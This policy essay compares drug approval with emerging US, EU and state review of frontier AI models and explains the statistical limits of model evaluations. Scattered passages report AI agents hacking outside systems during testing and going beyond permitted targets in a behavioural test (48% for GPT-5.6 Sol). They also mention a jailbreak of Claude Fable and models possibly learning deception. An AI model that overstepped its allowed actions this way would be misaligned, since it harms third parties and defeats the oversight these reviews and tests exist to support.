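On June 26 the government let selected government organizations use Mythos again. Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on June 30, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). By then Anthropic had added more safeguards, and it began restoring access on July 1. The restored product was more restricted and routed more of customers' requests to weaker models.

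### The delayed release of GPT-5.6

While Fable was still unavailable, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. The first group had 20 partners, according to Quartz (2026), and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees the government was approving customers one at a time.

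CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. The company released the model to the public on July 9, about two weeks after the limited release. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the government had given OpenAI a "green light". A White House official disputed this, saying "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models.

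The government's share of the two-week delay is hard to determine. OpenAI had told its customers that a staggered release was not its preferred approach, but it also planned two more weeks of testing by people before the full launch, according to Fortune (2026). If it would have done those tests anyway, the government's request may have delayed the launch only slightly. If it added them to satisfy the government, the review caused the whole delay. Estimates of the drug lag face the same difficulty.

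The official was right that OpenAI had no legal duty to agree. But Commerce had taken a competitor's best models off the market less than two weeks earlier, and OpenAI could not be sure that its own would stay available if it refused.

### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the order's deadline of August 1 and showed it to a group of companies three days later. They had no plans to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called this "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

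Most of what is known about the framework comes from people who attended or heard about the briefings. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present national security risks, but that officials had not clearly defined either condition. Companies should submit a model when it is nearly ready for launch. During the review, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment, and the company's own employees would have limited access to it. Limiting employees' access could matter a great deal, because an unreleased model can do harm inside the company that built it.

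The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. This spares their developers a review, but a check before release would be especially useful for these models because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already copied. By contrast, Commerce could make Anthropic switch off Fable because customers reached it through Anthropic's computers.

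Secrecy also affects competition. In early September, more than 25 organizations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. They argued that secrecy helped the largest companies, which had seen the rules, while most smaller and open-source developers had not (Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). Later applicants in Stern's study of medical devices could learn from what the FDA had accepted before, but a small AI company can't do this when the review's standard and results are both secret.

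The White House still had not released the framework on September 10, according to CBS News. In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) noted that there was still no public definition of a covered model and no criteria for choosing trusted partners. It also objected that the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. The FDA has a similar double role, but its standard is public and it often consults outside experts. The Federation proposes that government-sponsored research centres check the NSA's assessments. These centres do not depend on AI companies for money, and their secure facilities mean they could check the assessments without making the tests public.

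### The September accord and the bills in Congress

On September 29 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. The companies promised strong internal controls, an outside auditor to check whether the controls worked, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The White House announced no way of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

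Companies sometimes hold back a product voluntarily. The day before the signing, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. The accord lets companies decide whether to hold back a model, and they bear the commercial cost of waiting.

Members of Congress proposed firmer rules, but had not passed any by the end of September:

| Proposal | Main provisions | What happened |
|---|---|---|
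| Great American AI Act, June | Audits of the leading companies twice a year, and a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development | House Democrats rejected it within hours |
| FRONTIER Act, by August | Federal oversight led by a civilian agency | Proposed with support from both parties |
| Senate draft, September | A legal duty of care, a federal power to block unsafe models, and an override of state AI laws | Talks between the parties stalled |
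| Senator Mark Warner's bill | 45 days of government access before release | A Republican objection blocked it |

The Senate draft comes closest to the 1962 drug law because it would give the government an explicit veto (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). By late September it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). Warner promised to keep pressing for the separate access bill after the Republican objection (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, 2026). The Great American AI Act had run into trouble partly because labour unions and consumer groups opposed its freeze on state laws (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026).

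After the election, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposed a system based on the rules for nuclear materials and dangerous germs instead of those for drugs. Federal agencies would publish a scale of hazard levels within six months, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. More dangerous models would need stronger safeguards. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, as bank examiners do. They could follow a model while the company was building it, whereas a 30-day review covers only the nearly finished product. Companies that hid known risks would face legal consequences.

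### Europe and the American states

The European Union has stronger powers than the American government claims under the June order. The EU's AI Act already required companies to evaluate general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself and restrict their sale. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

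But a company can release a model without the Commission's approval, so the Commission's power to restrict sales is more like the FDA's power over drugs already on the market than the FDA's power over new ones. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, after models from both companies hacked outside systems during testing. These investigations may be the first test of the Commission's new powers.

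California, New York and Illinois do not require developers to get permission before releasing a model either. California's law, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York will require similar frameworks from January 2027, with incident reports due within 72 hours and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time. Illinois will also be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

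These laws are closer to post-market monitoring than to drug approval. They help the public learn what a company promised and what went wrong, but a company that follows its own framework can release a model that the state considers dangerous. The laws may matter outside the three states, since developers sell the same models everywhere. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in carrying out its law will influence AI governance nationally and abroad.

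### How the regimes compare with drug approval

The table below scores each regime on six elements of drug approval. "Deadline" means a limit on how long the regulator may take, so the states' deadlines for reporting incidents do not count. "Not needed" means that the regime issues no refusals, so there are none to explain or appeal.

| Regime | Compulsory tests | Public standard | Veto | Deadline | Stated reasons | Appeal |
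|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug approval | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| June order and framework | No | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| Export controls on Fable | No | No | Yes | No | Verbal only | Unclear |
| Request to limit GPT-5.6 | No | No | Disputed | No | Only in general terms | No |
| September accord | No | No | No | No | Not needed | Not needed |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Partly | After release | No | Yes | Yes |
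| California and New York | Partly | Company's own | No | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Illinois | Partly, with audits from 2028 | Company's own | No | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |

Some of these scores are matters of judgement. Drug approval gets only "partly" for its deadline because a drug doesn't automatically go on sale when the FDA misses its target. The June order limits the government's access to 30 days but doesn't limit how long trusted partners may have a model to themselves. The EU's standard is partly public because the law sets out companies' duties but no pass mark for a dangerous capability. EU institutions must give reasons for their decisions, and companies can challenge them in court. It is unclear whether companies can appeal against export controls, because Commerce's rules allow them to contest some decisions within the department, but Anthropic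 regained permission through private talks.

The states' low scores do not mean that they treat companies unfairly, because a law without a veto has little need for an appeal. The export controls are more troubling, because the government had the power to stop a product without publishing a standard, giving written reasons or meeting a time limit. Congress attached those protections to the FDA's veto, and drug companies have used them, sometimes for decades.

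### Licensing in disguise, or too weak?

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the American process "a licensing system in disguise". It opposes an FDA for AI, but considers the 2026 process worse in some respects. The FDA has to base its decisions on technical evidence about specific risks, Congress oversees it, and companies know roughly what it will ask for. The White House could threaten any company with whatever legal tool was available, and nobody outside the talks knew why Fable was considered too dangerous on June 12 but safe enough on June 30.

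Cato has good evidence of secret standards and unchecked power. Its further claim, that companies refusing the voluntary tests will face retaliation, does not follow from the Fable case, because Anthropic had cooperated with government testers before the launch and still lost access to its market. This suggests that cooperation offered little protection, which gives companies less reason to volunteer.

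Other critics think the process asks too little of companies. Senator Bernie Sanders said that the June order "is voluntary and does almost nothing to protect Americans", according to the law firm King & Spalding. A company that expects its model to fail the tests can decline to submit it, and may be the one whose model most needs testing. Makers of doubtful medicines had the same choice before 1962. (Even a compulsory review would protect people only if its tests could detect the danger.)

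These criticisms are compatible because they concern different powers. The voluntary programme can't compel a test or stop a release, but the export controls can stop a release without any test. The programme may also become less voluntary. Ropes & Gray, another law firm, warns that if most large companies take part, customers and courts may start treating participation as a basic standard of care. Because the NSA's criteria are classified, the public would have had no chance to comment on that standard.

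Congress could address much of both complaints with one law that required tests and limited the government's power to block a model. Anthropic supports a law letting the government block unsafe releases if the process is transparent and based on technical facts. Cato also wants Congress to replace the improvised system, though with narrower powers. Frazier and Rozenshtein warned on May 26 that without an orderly process, a White House under political pressure would improvise a response to the next AI threat and probably overreach. Lutnick sent his letter to Anthropic 17 days later, when the new order was in force but its framework was seven weeks away.

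## What is approved and who is protected, for drugs and for AI models

Drug approval and government tests of AI models protect different people. The 1962 law mainly protects patients from relying on drugs that don't work. The June 2026 order concerns models that could help someone attack computer systems, and the victims of an attack may never have used the model. The innovation losses that followed the 1962 law may therefore be a poor guide to the effects of testing AI. Companies and their customers also keep changing AI models and use them for almost anything, whereas a drug is a fixed molecule sold for a stated use.

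### Would tests for danger repeat the losses after 1962?

There is a simple argument that they need not:

1. New drugs became rarer after Congress made several changes at once, the most important of which was the efficacy requirement. Companies already had to show that drugs were safe.
2. Buyers can often find out whether an AI model is useful by trying it, so the government has less reason to demand proof.
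3. Most proposals for frontier models call for tests of danger, not of usefulness.
4. The losses that followed the 1962 law therefore need not follow from testing AI.

The drug record gives the first premise some support. Before 1962, the law required proof only of safety, and new drugs were far more common. Companies also spend much longer testing efficacy in phases 2 and 3 than finding a tolerable dose in phase 1.

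But no study has isolated the efficacy requirement from the other changes of 1962, some of which could have slowed the FDA's safety checks. Rogers's study of medical devices can't separate proof of efficacy from proof of safety either, because makers of high-risk devices must provide both.

Tests for danger also take time and money. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) point out in *An FDA for AI?* that most of the cost of approval comes from the experiments a company must run beforehand, not from the regulator's decision. That cost depends on how much danger the regulator wants to rule out. A trial must give a drug to about 30,000 people to have a 95% chance of including at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 10,000. That is ten times as many people as in the largest typical phase 3 trial. If Congress had kept the 1938 law and the FDA had demanded this much evidence of safety,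 developing a drug might have become even more expensive than it did.

Likewise, an AI company can finish a fixed list of hacking tasks, but it could never finish a test that required proof that no jailbreak exists. Testing for danger could therefore be much cheaper than proving efficacy, though it may not be.

### Can buyers judge AI for themselves?

Economists call products whose quality buyers learn by using them "experience goods." AI models are often experience goods. A programmer can run the code that a model writes, and an office can try two models on the same documents before paying for either. A patient who takes a drug to prevent a heart attack can't tell in a similar way whether it works.

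Other uses are harder to judge. People who ask a model about a rash or a contract often do so because they lack the knowledge to spot a mistake. The AI Now Institute argues that policymakers have focused on the harms of AI and neglected whether it works. It notes that researchers have often failed to reproduce published findings in machine learning, and it thinks some applications might not pass a serious test of efficacy.

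The institute also distinguishes the users of an AI system from its subjects, the people others use it on. An employer might screen 1,000 job applications with AI and save $20,000 in staff time. If the software wrongly rejects 50 good applicants but finds enough others to fill ten jobs, the employer is satisfied and buys it again. The mistake harms the rejected applicants, and the employer may never learn of it.

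Proof that the software picks good applicants would help in this case. But proof that a model works would do little to prevent cyberattacks, because a model that is very good at finding software flaws is useful to attackers as well as defenders. Efficacy trials screen out drugs that don't work, but a similar test for AI would not screen out a model that is dangerous because it works so well.

The AI Now Institute also argues that a regulator can't weigh risks against benefits without evidence of the benefits. A regulator who knew only that a model could help hackers would have trouble deciding whether to block it.

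This is a good reason to collect evidence of benefits, but not to require proof before every release. The regulator could ask for proof only when a test finds a serious danger. Under the June order, some of the evidence could come from the trusted partners who get early access.

### The conditions for drug-style approval

To test for danger, a regulator has to know what to test, who made it and when someone is developing it. Carpenter and Ezell set out the conditions that make drug approval workable. (Carpenter also led the study of the FDA's review deadlines.) They doubt that tests can cover harms nobody has imagined, but many of their concerns are about scope and enforcement:

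| Condition | Drugs | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiable product | A molecule that stays the same from the trials to the pharmacy | A model that its developer and customers can retrain or connect to new tools |
| Identifiable companies | Every application has a named sponsor | The largest developers are well known, but many other companies modify and deploy their models |
| Observable development | Human trials need the FDA's permission and involve doctors and hospitals | American developers need no permission to train a model or use it internally |
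| Control of unapproved products | Doctors, pharmacies and insurers help to keep them out | Anyone can download open-weight models, including foreign ones |

Fine-tuning (training an existing model further) can change a model's abilities and behaviour. Companies can also add "scaffolding", software that lets a model use tools or work with other models. A model that fails at hacking when it can only write text may succeed once it can run programs and learn from its errors.

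Claude Fable returned to the market with stronger safeguards, so the government was in effect judging the model and its safeguards together.

If every change to a model counted as a new product, a company that updated its model every two weeks would need 26 reviews a year. With 30-day reviews, two newer versions would be ready before the first review ended. But if only large changes counted, a small change that made the model dangerous could go unreviewed.

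Frequent changes also make it harder to learn from experience. The FDA can combine side-effect reports from 10,000 patients because they all take the same molecule. If 10,000 companies use differently modified models, an incident at one may be irrelevant to the others.

Open weights make this problem worse, because a regulator might know everything about the original model and never see the versions other people make from it. Carpenter and Ezell add that the companies deploying a model may lack the expertise, money and inside information to test it as well as its developer can. Doctors who prescribe drugs at least have professional training and can lose their licences.

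Some risks from AI models arise before release. A drug that fails in trials is usually shelved and harms nobody after that. An unreleased AI model can be stolen or do damage while its developer is testing it, as when models from Anthropic and OpenAI hacked outside systems. A review just before release comes too late to prevent either. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether companies should need approval earlier, for example before a large training run.

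Such runs may be hard to hide because they use so much computing power. But a small run can also produce a capable model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that beat many frontier models of its time at coding and mathematics. That year, California's governor vetoed a bill covering models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, and o1-mini almost certainly fell below that threshold. The o1 models also do better with more computing power and time to answer, which a threshold for training doesn't measure.

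Foreign developers are a greater problem for AI than for drugs. The FDA can keep a foreign drug out of American pharmacies, but a hacker abroad can use a foreign model against American companies even if nobody sells that model in the United States. Strict rules in one country could also drive development to another.

The history of drug regulation is mildly encouraging on this point. Carpenter and Ezell note that European countries once had weaker drug rules than the United States but later moved toward the American standard. However, European governments were protecting their own patients, while a country that hosts the developer of a dangerous AI model may suffer little of the harm the model causes.

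Carpenter and Ezell do not conclude that approval of AI models is impossible. Drug regulation took most of a century to develop, and it helped create the conditions it depends on. The FDA can see who is testing a drug partly because the law makes companies register it. Drug companies also have a reason to cooperate, since much of their profit comes from new products that still need approval. AI developers would have a similar reason, because they replace their models so often.

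### Off-label use and general-purpose models

Drug approval leaves off-label uses untested, and the FDA has traditionally not regulated how doctors practise medicine, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Off-Label Use of Prescription Drugs*. More than half of cancer drug use is off-label.

About 21% of prescriptions for the three leading drugs in each of 15 leading classes were off-label, according to a 2003 report cited in *Patterns and predictors of off-label prescription of psychiatric drugs*. *Patient-reported Outcomes as a Source of Evidence in Off-Label Prescribing* gives the same percentage and adds that 73% of the off-label prescriptions lacked scientific support. On these figures, about 15% of all the prescriptions were for unsupported off-label uses.

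Doctors sometimes discover valuable treatments this way, but several studies have found higher rates of adverse reactions in off-label use.

Off-label prescribing is less risky because the FDA has already examined the drug's side effects for at least one use, and a doctor decides who should take it. A general-purpose AI model often has no equivalent of either safeguard. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) notes that developers generally don't design these models for a specific medical use. Such a model has no approved use, so every use of it is in a sense off-label.

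Unlike a drug, an AI product can also go beyond its intended use without anyone choosing that. In one of the FDA's examples, software meant to summarize a doctor's conversation with a patient might add a diagnosis the doctor never mentioned.

AI models have no single intended use, and this is a bigger obstacle to proving efficacy than to testing for danger. Nobody could run a trial of everything people ask a chatbot to do, but a tester who wants to know whether a model can help with cyberattacks can ignore its many harmless uses.

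### Agreeing on changes in advance

The FDA already lets a company include a "predetermined change control plan" for updates in its application for a medical device that uses AI. FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025) describes the plan's three parts: a list of planned changes, the methods and pass marks for testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. If a change is on the list and passes its test, the company can release it without another application.

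One of the agency's examples is an imaging system that highlights possible cancers and is used with an imaging drug. The plan lets the company make the system faster if its accuracy stays above a fixed level. The company retrains the software to run 20% faster without losing accuracy, and releases the update. It then wants a version for a different dose of the drug. That change was not in the plan and could affect safety, so the company has to apply again.

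Companies have used such plans. The maker of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease, updated it under a plan the FDA had authorized with the original product. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same targets for detecting the disease and for avoiding false alarms. But the plans are optional and still uncommon. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found them in 28 of the 168 devices authorized in 2024.

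A plan for a frontier model would need a ceiling on dangerous abilities as well as a minimum standard for safeguards. Suppose reviewers clear a model that can complete 20% of a set of hacking tasks. The plan might allow updates as long as the score stays below 25% and the safeguards block at least 99% of harmful requests. The company could immediately release a faster version that scored 21% with equally effective safeguards, but a version that scored 40% would need a new review.

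The limit must be measured from the version that reviewers cleared. If each update could instead score up to five points more than the last, ten increases of two points would take the model from 20% to 40% without review. To guard against this, the FDA asks companies to compare each changed version with the original device and to assess the combined effect of all the changes.

Change plans would work less well for a new generation of models. The FDA wants a plan to list a few specific changes that a company can test, and the device must keep its intended use. Developers train new frontier models partly to gain abilities that they can't specify beforehand. As of November 2024, the FDA had not authorized any AI that continues to learn after release, even in medical devices.

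### Approving each use

A regulator could also approve the products that companies build with a general-purpose model, rather than the model itself. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. Its approach would require device makers to evaluate the finished device, not the model inside it, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The evidence required could depend on how much the software does by itself and how harmful a wrong answer would be. Software that changes a patient's drug dose automatically would then need more evidence than software that explains a mild illness.

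The AI Now Institute likewise thinks that the FDA's methods are best suited to particular applications, because a tester can check whether the product works for its purpose. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) explains that the FDA is considering an approach modelled on the training and licensing of doctors. The software would first undergo standard tests of knowledge and safety. Researchers would then test it more realistically, such as on data from real patients or in a clinical study.

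But the maker of a medical device may know little about the model inside it and have no control over when the developer changes it. The FDA suggests that developers could voluntarily send it information about their models, which device makers could then cite in their applications. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that this would not authorize the model for any use, and that device makers would still have to prove their own products safe and effective.

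The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for better monitoring afterwards. Lenz is sceptical, because the agency's device centre has suggested this before but been reluctant to do it.

A regulator that accepts weaker evidence at first needs some way to make companies produce the rest. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies.

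Approval by use is a reasonable way to check whether AI works in medicine, where a hospital may apply to diagnose patients with it. But it offers little protection against deliberate misuse, because a criminal won't ask for permission to hack a bank. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a model might learn to deceive people during training, and that its users generally couldn't detect this.

Rules about use can also burden many more businesses than rules for developers. A bill that Texas legislators seriously considered until March 2025 would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affected people's access to jobs, loans and other services. As Ball and Ramakrishnan read the bill, a business might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

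### Overseeing the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that the government regulate the large companies that develop frontier AI instead of concentrating on individual models or uses. Their sample law covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year developing general-purpose AI. They compare these companies to banks, where an internal failure can make a safe financial product risky overnight. A drug's maker, by contrast, usually can't make it more dangerous once it has left the factory.

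Under this approach, the regulator doesn't have to decide what counts as a new model. It could require a company to report regularly on any dangerous abilities it has found in its models. The company would also have to report any major decision that could substantially increase the danger, whether the company called it a new release, an update or a new way of training.

The regulator could also look at risks that a test of one model would miss. In an example from Ball and Ramakrishnan, a company has a highly capable model without secret information about biological weapons and a weaker model with it. Each might pass its own test, but the two could be dangerous together. Oversight of companies could also cover the theft of research secrets, sabotage by employees and the use of models before release.

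This would require many skilled inspectors. Carpenter and Ezell report that American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and that regulators receive hundreds or thousands of measurements from each bank every quarter. AI developers' records are much less consistent than banks' records. But there are far fewer AI developers to inspect, since Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American companies at the frontier.

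Company oversight can be strict or lenient. It might require only public reports, or it might involve licences and continuous inspection, as at nuclear power plants. Without a power to stop a release, it would not be approval regulation at all, but a regulator could combine it with change plans and approval by use. This table shows which problems each could address:

| Problem | Change plans | Approval by use | Company oversight |
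|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent small updates | Yes | Only with a change plan | Yes |
| Tools added by customers | Only if listed in the plan | Yes, for approved products | Partly |
| Use inside the company before release | No | No | Yes |
| Open-weight models that others modify | No | Only if the user seeks approval | Only before release |
| Foreign developers | Only if they seek approval | Only for products sold in the United States | Only if American law reaches them |

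A company might try to avoid oversight by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan think regulators could deal with this, because banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one. They are more worried that dangerous abilities will spread to companies well below the spending threshold. If a $50 million model could eventually help someone make a biological weapon, a rule for companies that spend $1 billion would not cover it.

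They admit they don't have a very good answer to this problem. Governments could restrict who may possess such models, but this would threaten personal liberty and might not work unless other countries cooperated. They are more confident that society should invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, partly by using frontier models for defence.

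## What clinical trials and model evaluations can show

A government has to base its decisions on tests, whether it approves AI models, particular uses of them or the companies that make them. Drug regulators rely mainly on randomised trials, which can show whether a drug works and how likely the result is to be a fluke. Tests of AI models can reveal dangerous abilities and faulty safeguards, but they are much less useful for showing that a model is safe.

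### Why a randomised trial can support a decision

In Pfizer's trial of torcetrapib, its failed heart drug, 93 people died in the group that took the drug and 59 died in the comparison group. Without the comparison group, it would have been hard to tell whether the drug had contributed to the 93 deaths.

Pfizer had assigned patients at random, so the two groups were probably similar in age, health and everything else that affects survival. Statisticians can therefore calculate how often chance alone would produce a gap this large. If torcetrapib made no difference and the groups were equal in size, each of the 152 deaths was as likely to occur in one group as the other. A split at least as uneven as 93 to 59 would then happen less than 1% of the time.

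Deaths are also easy to define and count, and the patients resembled those who would have taken the drug if it had gone on sale. Researchers normally choose the main outcome and the pass mark before they see any results. Otherwise they could measure 20 outcomes of a useless drug and expect one to look significant at the usual 5% level by luck.

### What zero events can show

Trials are worse at ruling out rare harms. Suppose that 3,000 patients take a drug and none of them has liver failure. The true risk may still be above zero. If each patient has a probability p of liver failure, the chance that all n patients escape it is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The upper limit on p, at 95% confidence, is the value that makes this chance 5%:

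(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 3,000 patients, the limit is one in 1,000. If a million people later took the drug, up to about 1,000 could have liver failure even though the trial found no cases. The true number could also be zero, because 3/n is an upper limit.

People may use a popular AI model billions of times. The next table applies the same rule to a catastrophe that never happens in testing.

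| Tests without a catastrophe | Upper limit on the risk per use | Catastrophes per billion uses at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 |

Even three billion tests without a catastrophe could not rule out an average of one catastrophe per billion uses. A bad reaction to a drug usually harms one patient, but an AI catastrophe could harm thousands of people, so even one would be too many. Showing that the chance of any catastrophe in a billion uses is below 1% would take 300 billion tests without one.

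Testers need far fewer tests if they concentrate on dangerous situations. Suppose one use in a million is a serious attempt to get help with an attack, so a billion uses include 1,000 attempts. If testers make 3,000 similar attempts and all of them fail, the upper limit on the success rate is one in 1,000, or about one success per billion uses. This gives the same assurance as three billion random tests, but only if the testers' attempts are like those of real attackers, who may have more time and can share any method that succeeds.

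The same arithmetic makes it hard to measure a model's reliability. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates that it would need about 300 highly varied tasks of each length to measure 99% reliability, and 3/300 is 1%. The tasks would also have to be nearly faultless. If 2% of them were broken, no model could score above 98%, so every model would appear to miss the 99% standard.

### Three kinds of model evaluation

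Capability tests measure what a model can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a METR paper, introduced the time horizon, a widely cited measure. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then estimates how long a task can be before the model fails half the time. The outcome is usually clear because a computer can check whether the code works.

The sample of tasks is a bigger problem, because tasks that a computer can grade may be unlike most real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compared task lengths projected from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the projected lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Part of the gap may come from the projections rather than the tests, but a regulator could not assume that a model's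 score reflects its performance at work.

Some capability tests are also very small. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which OpenAI asked its model to predict the results of 21 unpublished biology experiments. Using unpublished results is a good precaution because the model cannot have memorised them. But if a model got 14 of the 21 right, its true success rate could be from about 43% to 85%.

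In adversarial testing, often called red-teaming, people try to make a model do something that its safeguards should prevent. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested GPT-6.2 Astra this way for OpenAI before its release. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version, with some outside filters switched off, that rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening. The versions with full safeguards already refused these requests, and OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every one.

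A developer can fix a model during testing, but a drug company cannot change a molecule halfway through a trial. Once a developer has fixed a model in response to a test, passing the same test is weaker evidence, since the fix may not work for different requests. Adversarial tests also have no known error rate. They can prove that a weakness exists, but when an attack fails, the testers may simply not have been clever enough. Claude Fable's safeguards, for example, had withstood extensive testing before a reported jailbreak led the government to suspend the model.

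Behavioural tests examine what a model tends to do when nobody is trying to trick it. OpenAI built one after its agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into another company's systems in July 2026. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the target it is allowed to attack. OpenAI reported that the older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did this in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none.

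The comparison with an older model makes this result much more informative, but the 3/n rule still applies to the count of zero failures. The upper limit on the failure rate would be 3% with 100 cases and 0.3% with 1,000. OpenAI acknowledged in an update to the model's safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that finding no failures in its tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

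| Test | Defined outcome | Comparison | Sample like real use | Known error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised drug trial | Yes | Randomly assigned control group | Usually close | Yes |
| Capability test | Usually | Other models, or people | Often not | Partly |
| Adversarial test | Usually | Sometimes an older model | Deliberately extreme | No |
| Behaviour test | Usually | Often an older model | Varies | Only for situations like those in the test |

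Developers can make the sample more realistic. The GPT-6 Astra System Card describes forecasting misbehaviour by simulating the work that OpenAI's staff give its coding agent. For its adversarial tests, OpenAI used difficult requests from real customers and human red-teamers.

AI testers also have one advantage over medical researchers because they can give two models exactly the same task and repeat it 100 times, whereas a patient cannot both take a drug and not take it. Testers therefore do not need random assignment to compare two models, though they do need it to measure how much a model helps the people who use it.

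### A randomised trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the closest equivalent of a clinical trial to test whether AI models help beginners learn laboratory skills that someone could misuse. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

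The participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks based on the steps needed to produce a virus. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters switched off. The researchers registered the trial beforehand, and the staff who judged the results did not know which participants had used AI.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a 76% reduction in the success rate to a 2.6-fold increase, so the result does not show that AI made no difference.

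The trial was imprecise because the tasks were much harder than the researchers expected. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. With so few successes, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A trial would need at least 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

Other results suggest that AI helped a little. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and 69% of its members succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They designed this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

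Leading models had already outperformed experts on written tests of laboratory biology. Yet participants in both groups found YouTube more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone. Written tests are similar to surrogate endpoints, and these appear to be a poor guide to how much AI helps beginners.

The trial's main limitation is that its results dated quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic released new models while it was under way, so the treatment itself changed. The results appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session, and the companies have since replaced all the models involved. A drug trial, by contrast, remains relevant for decades because the molecule does not change.

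The participants also had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never gave a model an image of their work. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case. Other researchers could repeat the trial with newer models, but its eight weeks of laboratory work would take longer than the 30-day review in the June 2026 order.

### Harms that nobody has listed

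A trial can measure a harm only if researchers record it. Carpenter and Ezell argue that drug reviewers know where to look for most dangers. Many drugs strain the liver, for instance, and researchers have studied this for decades. They can detect the damage and estimate how often it will lead to a transplant or death.

AI testers have no comparable list of harms, and often cannot assign probabilities to the harms they do list. Carpenter and Ezell point out that red teams tend to study dangers people have already imagined. Their example is the bank stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

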